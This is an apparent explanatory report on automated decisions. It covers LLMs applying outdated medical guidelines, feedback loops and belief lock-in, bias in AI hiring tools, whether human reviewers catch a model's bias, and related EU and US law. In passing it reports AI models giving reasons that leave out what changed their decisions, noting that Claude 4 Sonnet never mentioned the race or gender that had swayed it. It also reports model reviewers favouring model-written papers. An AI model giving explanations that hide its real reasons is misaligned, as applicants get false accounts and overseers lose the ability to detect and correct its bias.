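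General tests of whether models follow guidelines can miss such errors, because a new edition of a guideline usually repeats much of the old one. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models could appear to follow guidelines published after the models were released, partly because of this overlap.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and one of the other wrong answers 3%, so most of its wrong recommendations were outdated ones.

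Models did worse on newer guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping sharply at the date their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because more people have cited them. But when a question asked what an older guideline had said, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. If old text simply outweighed new text, they should have done better on these questions. They seem to default to the latest advice in their training data, without reliably linking it to the date it came into force.

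A hospital could try to solve this by letting the model search for the current guideline. In the same study, one search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 percentage points, while another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure the researchers examined, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. For each change, the models received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, so they didn't need to search for it. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of the changes and gave a clinically correct answer 92% of the time, but only 78% of its answers included every relevant part of the change.

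Many incomplete answers left something out, such as which patients the new advice applied to. Far fewer answers kept the old advice. Qwen3-4B, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, did so in 5.9% of its answers, and in 4.3% when told to prioritise the new evidence. The prompt also included the old recommendation, which may have encouraged this error. GPT-5 did most of the grading, but two clinicians who checked 300 answers found a similar gap between recognising a change and applying it fully.

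A model can also make the opposite mistake and follow flawed text in its prompt too readily, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes. An employee who uploads the wrong document could therefore replace a correct rule with an incorrect one.

### Peer review and new ideas

In science, reviewers help decide which papers get published and which projects get funded. If models took over this work and favored familiar topics, new ideas could become harder to publish. Later models would then be trained on the published papers, which would include even fewer examples of unfamiliar work.

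In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of papers submitted to a major AI conference, and combined the results into a ranking. The papers that would have been accepted under this ranking averaged 20.0 citations, slightly more than the 19.4 for those that human reviewers accepted.

However, the ranking favoured less novel topics, measured by how similar each paper's abstract was to the closest match at the same conference. It accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn, while human reviewers accepted 50%. In robotics, the ranking accepted 56% and human reviewers 32%. Citation counts would be a poor way to detect this shift, because papers on popular topics have more potential readers to cite them.

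The researchers suggest that the model may have handled difficult mathematics poorly. GPT-4o mini was a small model from 2024, and its successors are much better at mathematics, so the gap in learning theory may have narrowed. But several other studies listed in *Justice in Judgment* (2025) also found that model reviewers give more weight to technical soundness than to novelty, or penalise innovative work.

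Models may also favour papers written in their own style, as they did with résumés. In the simulations of *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored model-written papers above matched human-written papers. Human judges compared the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers had most favoured the model's paper. Without knowing who had written each paper, they preferred the human's 57% of the time and the model's 33%. Human judges and model reviewers probably disagree less about typical papers.

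A panel that selects ideas could automate its choices by training a model on its past decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that the model would inherit the panel's biases, because people rarely build the rejected ideas to find out whether they would have worked. This is the selective-labels problem again, with outcomes missing for ideas rather than people.

Reviewers already use AI, though mostly as an aid. *Justice in Judgment* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for the same conference in 2024 were AI-assisted. It is less clear whether this has narrowed research. The largest study of topics, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that papers using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. But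 most of the papers using AI used older kinds, and scientists chose the topics themselves. Hao and colleagues found that researchers tend to use AI where data are plentiful, which could explain the narrower range even if no model judged any ideas.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that post-training steers language models' hypotheses towards the existing consensus, because it rewards answers that human raters find familiar.

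### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) offers the most developed theory of how people and a language model could together become stuck on a false belief.

In their mathematical model, a group of users tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of people with career breaks who succeed in a job. Each user keeps making observations, which contain random errors. In every round, the users tell an AI their estimates and how confident they are. The AI combines these and announces the result, which the users then combine with their own observations. Because they don't realise that the AI's answer already contains their earlier estimates, they treat it as independent evidence and count the same evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence back to the AI.

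Trust is a number that sets how much weight one party gives the other's evidence. At 1, they count it in full, and at 0.1, they count it at a tenth of its claimed strength. The group can become locked in if:

number of users × AI's trust in users × users' trust in AI > 1

With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 1. If both trust values rise to 0.12, the product is 1.44. Each round trip between the AI and the users then multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1.44, so after ten round trips its weight is 38 times as large. New observations arrive at a steady rate, too slowly to outweigh it. If both trust values are 0.08, the product is 0.64, and after ten round trips only about 1% of the repeated evidence's weight remains. New observations then outweigh it, and the group finds the true value.

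Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the group has zero probability of settling on the exact truth, but their theorem doesn't establish how large the error will be. With 100 users, many of the random errors in the early observations would cancel out, so the group might end up close to the truth but far too confident.

Even millions of users may not be enough to exceed the threshold, because the AI's trust in each user may fall as the group grows. Suppose the AI divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, so that each of 100 users received 0.01. The product would then equal the users' trust in the AI, whatever the size of the group, and would exceed 1 only if they trusted the AI's evidence more than their own.

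The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an expert who read all the opinions and issued a summary, which the simulated people used to revise their views. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, the group's average opinion moved towards one extreme, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

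This shows that such a loop can produce lock-in, but the set-up made it likely. The instructions specified how much the agents should trust the expert, the agents received no new evidence, and one small model played every role. Real people might have argued back or consulted someone else.

### What real conversations showed

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect outside a simulation, using WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

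Users' messages to GPT-4 became less diverse on these subjects over the year, as the hypothesis predicts, but messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. Both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all subjects, messages to both models became less diverse.

They then checked whether diversity started to fall faster when the website switched to a new version of a model, which might have learned from more recent users. On the main measure, this happened after all three switches they could study, but an alternative measure moved slightly in the opposite direction after one of them. In a separate analysis, they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

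Something else could have changed around the dates of the switches, and the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. The measure is also indirect, because people who ask a chatbot about a narrower range of subjects haven't necessarily come to agree with each other. Even if they have, what they agree on may be true.

### From conversations to decisions

The lock-in study concerns beliefs that people form in conversation, not automated decisions, but the same double counting could occur in both. Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on its caseworkers' rulings, the caseworkers start to follow the model, and the agency trains the next model on their new rulings. Each round of agreement would look like new support for the rule they were applying, although nobody had checked it again.

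*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives some evidence that double counting drives such loops. It trained models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In simulated exchanges between people and an AI, this reduced drift and two related errors by 65% to 91% on average. An agency could do the same only if its records showed which rulings had followed a model's advice.

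A chatbot user who distrusts an answer can ignore it, but an applicant's distrust doesn't undo a rejection. The users in the lock-in study's mathematical model also keep making their own observations, which eventually correct the group if trust is low enough. An employer whose system rejects everyone with a career break doesn't observe how those applicants would perform in the job, so it could keep a false assumption about them even under conditions in which the model's users would have found the truth.

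Removing people from decisions may also reduce variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and agents balanced diversity and creativity better. Revising a story is very different from judging a claim, but in both cases people may introduce variations that a model would not.

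### Faster change, at the vendor's choice

Automated decisions could also speed up changes in norms, because human institutions are often slow to change. The kidney formula kept its adjustment for race for 22 years, through several revisions, until doctors and communities campaigned against it across many institutions. If hospitals had all used one vendor's model, the vendor could have removed the adjustment everywhere with a single update.

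Developers have also updated models more often than the value-lock argument assumed, although an update may not involve full retraining. WildChat covers only about a year but includes three versions of GPT-3.5. The pain audits and the apparent reversal of racial bias in hiring tests suggest that models' behaviour can change a great deal between generations.

But an update may not reach everyone. Young and Matthews note that hospitals increasingly run open models on their own hardware to protect privacy and reduce costs, and the developer can't change those copies remotely. An organisation that has tested and approved one version also has a reason to keep using it.

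The same rule also isn't right everywhere, because treatment thresholds and approved drugs differ between countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* warns that models trained mostly on US medical text may default to US practice. A worldwide update could correct an outdated rule in one country while replacing a sound one in another. It would also make mistakes harder to detect. When hospitals drop a rule one at a time, researchers can compare those that have changed with those that haven't. If all hospitals switch at once, researchers can only compare results from before and after.

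No professional body decides when social norms have changed. Bender and colleagues give the example of online sexual harassment, which men and women judge differently. Any definition built into a system will match only some people's views. A vendor that updates the definition decides the question for all its customers at once, possibly without telling them, and could restore an old norm as quickly as it removed one.

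## Do people decide better, and do human reviewers catch a model's bias?

A biased model could still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Human review does not protect people from the model's bias if the reviewer simply follows the model. Researchers have studied both possibilities, mostly in hiring.

### How much do employers discriminate?

The best human baseline is the paired-résumé audit in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), which used more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Compared with a distinctively white name, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%.

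Gao and colleagues measured almost the same gap, 2.12 points, for GPT-3.5-turbo. Most of the later models they tested had smaller gaps, and none of those models clearly favoured white names. On that test, many models discriminated less than large employers do. But with Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts, some models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 11 points, several times the employers' gap. So whether a model is fairer than the recruiters it replaces depends partly on the prompt.

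Individual companies also varied widely around the employers' average. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across firms, nearly as large as the gap itself. Most firms discriminated mildly and a few heavily, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

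This variety gives applicants a way around discrimination that they would lose if employers shared a model. But Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at firms that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers. Central control may therefore reduce bias, although these firms could also differ from the others in other ways.

Some of the 108 companies may have used software to screen the applications, so the baseline may not reflect only human decisions. The gaps were similar across the outside providers that run the firms' hiring websites, which suggests that screening software did not cause the differences between firms.

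### People and machines judging real applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest field experiment on AI in hiring. Working with a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines, the researchers randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

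Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of the applicants interviewed by a person and 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired were no less productive. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

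The likely reason is that the AI collected better information. Its interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the kinds of answers that predicted an offer in human-led interviews. The experiment is therefore good evidence for automating interviews, but it did not test automated decisions. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and for those candidates they relied less on the interview and more on the language test. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the partner company.

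Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a widely used commercial tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool is built on an older kind of language model and was trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Its scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who, a year later, had found a new job, left unemployment or reached a senior position.

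The recruiters made familiar human mistakes. Their scores changed with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced their scores for the rest. They also bunched their scores together, which made it harder to tell strong candidates from average ones.

Shortlists based on the tool's scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' shortlists, and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities. This doesn't prove that the tool was less biased. It scored women about 0.25 standard deviations above men, which would be fair only if the women really were better candidates. The recruiters' gap was smaller, about 0.11 standard deviations in favor of men, and could be due to chance.

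The recruiters also had different information from the tool. They watched or listened to the applicant, which could reveal gender and often race, while the tool read a transcript. A recruiter who read the same transcript might have made fairer judgements too. The platform that supplies the tool serves more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies. If the same tool later scored some of these applicants elsewhere, its earlier scores would partly have predicted its own later ones.

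Other field evidence is less favourable to machines. In the pymetrics hiring records, Bommasani and colleagues found that 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position that failed the usual US test for adverse impact on Black applicants. But those records don't show how recruiters would have treated the same people. Together, the field studies suggest that a well-built tool can predict success better than recruiters do, but they don't establish that a general-purpose language model with an employer's own prompt would do the same.

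### Do reviewers correct a biased model?

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a biased model would sway people choosing job candidates.

They recruited 575 people in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who rejected the fifth had to pick either two white candidates and one other, or the reverse. They first chose without advice, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI with no bias, moderate bias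 or severe bias. The moderate bias copied the preferences of the real embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates for eight well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
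|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They followed the severe bias about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-paid jobs. The recommendations still influenced people who called them poor.

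Taking an implicit association test first may have weakened the effect. Participants who began with this timed sorting task, which companies often use in training on unconscious bias, picked candidates who defied racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. The order of the tasks made a statistically significant difference overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% is tentative. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant also resisted a severe bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs, but a severe bias in the opposite direction swayed them as much as anyone else. People may be able to resist a bias they recognise, but that would not help much if a model's bias is unfamiliar.

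The experiment probably exaggerates how closely a careful recruiter would follow a model. The main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's advice to break a tie. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased list and one severely biased list, too few to notice a pattern. Jabarian and Henkel also cite studies in which judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations and people reading medical scans gave too little weight to AI predictions. Overrides improve decisions only if they are right more often than the recommendations they replace.

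### When the reviewer absorbs the bias

Reviewers can record their own opinion before they see the model's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that this doesn't fully protect them from the model's bias, because a biased system can change the opinions they go on to form.

Their participants looked briefly at 12 faces and judged whether the group was more happy or more sad on average. Half the groups were sad. The first 50 people called 53% of them sad, and a neural network trained on their answers called 65% sad. New participants then judged each group, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they called about 50% of the groups sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61% sad in their first answers.

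Other people's answers had no such effect. Participants changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a person. Part of the difference came from the label, since participants also deferred more to human answers when told an AI had produced them.

A good system can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a task about moving dots, participants who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate in their own first estimates, and those who worked with a biased one became more biased. The two effects were equally strong, but participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one had.

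Judging faces and dots is much simpler than judging a benefit claim, and these sessions were short. But if the effect carries over to such claims, a reviewer who works with a biased model every day would gradually stop being an independent check on it. If the organisation also trained its next model on the reviewer's decisions, that model would learn the bias too.

Inconsistent reviewers could make a model's bias worse. When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on accurate labels with a 3% slant towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same slant, it labelled every group of faces sad. The random labels had no real pattern to learn, so the network could match the most labels by always giving the more common answer.

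### Why one case at a time isn't enough

Even an attentive and independent reviewer can miss a bias, because a single file may contain no sign of it. Suppose a model rejects 60% of applicants with career breaks and 50% of equally good applicants without them. Of every 60 rejected people with career breaks, 50 would have been rejected anyway. The other ten were rejected because of the bias, but nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 50, and each rejection may come with a sensible explanation.

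The pattern can be seen only by counting decisions across many applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point gap with a standard statistical test, an analyst would need about 390 applicants from each group, and about 6,500 from each for a gap as small as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. A reviewer who sees a few dozen files a week and keeps no tally has little chance of noticing either gap. Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies as likely discriminators only because they had applied for up to 125 different jobs at each company.

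The problem is worse for a reviewer who sees only the people a model accepted. Suppose 1,000 of the graduate scheme's 10,000 applicants have career breaks and are as good as the others. A fair shortlist of 300 would include about 30 of them, but the model's has only 15. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can't tell whether few such people applied or the model rejected too many. If she picks 100 people from it fairly, about five will have career breaks instead of ten. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study, who barely looked at the candidates marked red, would have had the same difficulty.

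### When a human check helps

Human reviewers are best at finding errors that are visible in the file, such as a misread date or a missing payslip, but they can miss some of these too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes experiments in which human checkpoints and more careful prompts reduced different kinds of unsupported claims in résumés, but neither removed every subtle error.

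Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Suppose a model rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who catches 30% of the wrongful rejections corrects 30 cases, but if she also overturns 5% of the 900 correct ones, she adds 45 new mistakes. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

share of rejections that are wrong × share of those she corrects > share that are right × share of those she overturns

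In this example, the reviewer would have to overturn wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate she overturns right ones. If a wrongful rejection does twice as much harm as a wrongful acceptance, that threshold falls to four and a half times. In Michigan, where most of the automatic fraud findings were overturned on re-examination, almost any genuine review would have helped.

A reviewer is more likely to meet this standard if she has information the model lacked, as a benefits officer does after phoning the claimant. She also needs enough time and the authority to disagree. Seeing a model's answers can change her opinions, so she should judge some cases without ever seeing its answer. These cases should include rejections as well as acceptances, and someone should compare the results across groups.

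In an earlier field experiment by Avery and other researchers, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores. *No Thoughts Just AI* describes a biased AI influencing people's judgments too. Showing people a model's scores can therefore reduce or spread bias, depending on how biased the scores are.

Many official policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the public policy researcher Ben Green argues that most evidence contradicts this assumption, although he describes one case in which staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. He also worries that requiring oversight can make a flawed system seem legitimate. An agency can justify adopting a tool it would otherwise struggle to defend by saying that a reviewer will catch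 its mistakes. The agency and the vendor can then blame the reviewer for any that get through.

The objection is strongest where an agency has never measured how well its reviewers perform. This doesn't mean that agencies should remove them, since an unreliable reviewer may still catch a disastrous error. But such an agency can't use the reviewers' presence as evidence that the system is safe.

### Does a person deserve a human decision?

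Some people object to automated decisions even when the results are good, because they believe people are entitled to have a human make certain decisions about them.

According to this argument, someone who takes away a person's income or accuses them of fraud owes them a justification. The decision-maker has to give reasons, listen to the reply, be capable of changing their mind, and take responsibility for the result. A language model can write reasons, but no one can hold it responsible, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning, for instance, never mentioned race or gender in the cases where they had changed its decision. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, just as a correct verdict does not excuse a court for refusing to hear the defendant.

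The usual reply is that the person affected may care more about the decision itself. A claimant who can't pay the rent may prefer a correct payment today to a sympathetic hearing in three months. Human decision-makers don't always show respect, either. A recruiter who spends five seconds on an application doesn't listen to the applicant, and may be prejudiced against her. In the Philippine experiment, 3.3% of surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0% after a human one. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

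But those applicants knew that a person would make the final decision, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they would accept a decision made by a machine. Other applicants reacted badly to automation. In the study of technology jobs, 68% of those invited to a live online interview with a person took part, compared with 40% of those invited to record their answers alone. Strong candidates dropped out too, and women did so more often than men. In a separate survey, people with relevant skills rated the recorded format as less fair.

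Talking to a recording seems to have put applicants off more than the prospect of being judged by a machine. Telling them that AI, rather than a person, would evaluate the recording lowered completion by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. In the earlier experiment that Avery worked on, AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates, partly because women expected human evaluators to be biased.

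People's preferences matter if a person may waive a right to a human decision, though they can't settle what people are owed. Someone who fears a prejudiced official could then choose the machine, provided the human alternative is a real hearing without a much longer wait. The case for a human decision is stronger for an accusation of fraud than for a place on a shortlist, because the accusation condemns the person's conduct. Few people would demand a human decision when a machine has correctly approved their claim, so an agency could automate approvals and leave refusals to people.

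*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them. But applicants can't see how carefully the manager read the file, so a review that never changes a decision could reassure them just as well while leaving the model's bias in place.

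## What does the law require?

Few of the relevant laws mention language models, but most cover automated decisions of any kind, so they apply equally to a chatbot prompted by an employer and to software like MiDAS. Some laws forbid organisations from relying on a machine alone, some let people contest the result, and some require tests for discrimination. One provision of EU law directly addresses feedback loops. Several of the newest rules haven't taken effect yet.

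| Rule | Main effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Restricts solely automated decisions | In force since 2018, amendment proposed |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Human oversight, testing, control of feedback loops | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Allows most automated decisions, with safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
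| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Yearly bias audits of hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Civil rights regulations (California) | Apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools | In force since October 2025 |
| Privacy regulations (California) | Notice, explanation, opt-out | Duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | No firing or disciplining by machine alone | Starts in July 2027 |
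| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Notice, explanation, human review | Starts in January 2027 |

### Bans on relying on a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. Regulators treat this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer with 10,000 applications might rely on the contract exception, since the regulators' guidance accepts that employers who receive very large numbers of applications may need software to sift out irrelevant ones.

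The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who plays no real part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company could have been held to account for the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

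The same reasoning could apply to recruitment software. If a vendor's model gives an applicant 66 and the employer rejects almost everyone below 70, the vendor may legally be making the decision, even if a recruiter approves each rejection. The court didn't say how closely a customer must follow a score before the vendor counts as the decision-maker. In SCHUFA's case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

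In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and an organisation could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Supporters regard this as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a second paper, EDRi argues that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the changes to the AI Act had been provisionally agreed in May, but the changes to the GDPR had not. The original Article 22 applies unless the Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

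California has adopted a narrower ban that covers only discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first version in October 2025, calling it overbroad and duplicative, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. He signed its successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that seven of nine union-backed AI bills became law, including SB 947.

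Under the final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use it if that person finds it inaccurate or can't corroborate it. The worker gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them. Once officials show that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it followed these rules or did not rely primarily on the system. Putting the burden of proof on the employer helps because outsiders can rarely tell how carefully a manager read a file.

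However, the reviewer may corroborate a result with the same data that produced it, and that check would have missed Michigan's wage-averaging errors. The penalty is only $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the law. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) lists the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as the law's enforcers.

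The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build the system. It classes most AI used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. A person has to approve each result only in some cases where the system identifies people from biometric data. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch could satisfy Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR requires something closer to a gate. Organisations in the EU have to comply with both.

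The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Rights to contest a decision

Britain has largely replaced its ban with a right to object afterwards. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The graduate scheme's software could therefore lawfully reject the applicant with the career break, but she could then put her case to a person.

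An applicant would need to know what to contest. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Such an account is hard to provide for a language model's decision, because the model's written reasoning may leave out whatever changed the result, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did with race and gender. An organisation could therefore unknowingly give an applicant a clear but false explanation.

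California's privacy regulations, which apply to larger businesses, cover hiring as well as dismissal. A business must notify people before it automates a significant decision about them, explain on request how it used the technology, and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. These rules don't apply if a person who can interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This review is close to a human check, but the regulations don't set a minimum time for it.

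Colorado at first went further, with a 2024 law that required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, and focuses on notice, explanations, correction of wrong data and human review after an unfavourable decision. This moves the work of finding bias from the organisation, which holds all the records, to individuals who each see only one decision.

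Applicants in the United States may also have rights under a much older law. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job seekers argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, like the files that credit bureaus compile. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, explains that the plaintiffs don't have to show discrimination. They object that Eightfold gathered outside data, some of it from social media, and scored them without telling them or giving them a chance to dispute the results. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media.

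If the plaintiffs win, an employer would have to get an applicant's permission for such a report and show it to her before rejecting her because of it. She could then dispute mistakes, such as a misread date. This would help less against a penalty for career breaks, because her file would correctly show the break. The question was undecided when Mills wrote in October 2026.

### Discrimination law and the Workday case

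US discrimination law can apply to a bias that no single applicant could notice. Under the disparate impact doctrine in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a group can be unlawful even if the employer intended no harm. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. This doctrine suits language models because nobody has to prove what a model "intended". Title VII also protects every race and both sexes, so the preferences for Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found could be unlawful too.

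Federal agencies once promised to enforce these rules when software is involved. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), they said that existing laws apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". They also said that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their technology.

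The Trump administration reversed course in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on the doctrine. Mills reports that the Justice Department went further in a June 2026 memorandum, arguing that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII. In September, attorneys general from 14 states responded that the doctrine remains valid and that they will enforce it under their own states' laws.

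An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But they lose the help of a federal agency that can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. An applicant with only her own rejection letter has little chance of proving a pattern of discrimination.

The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023. He says employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. Workday was not the employer, but in an earlier ruling Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against it to proceed because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves, as Dunham reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

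On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled again, rejecting Workday's argument that California law can't protect people in other states who apply for jobs outside California (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The allegation that Workday directed the screening from its California headquarters was enough for the claims to continue. At a hearing earlier that month, she had called the company's position "odd" and suggested that it could expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

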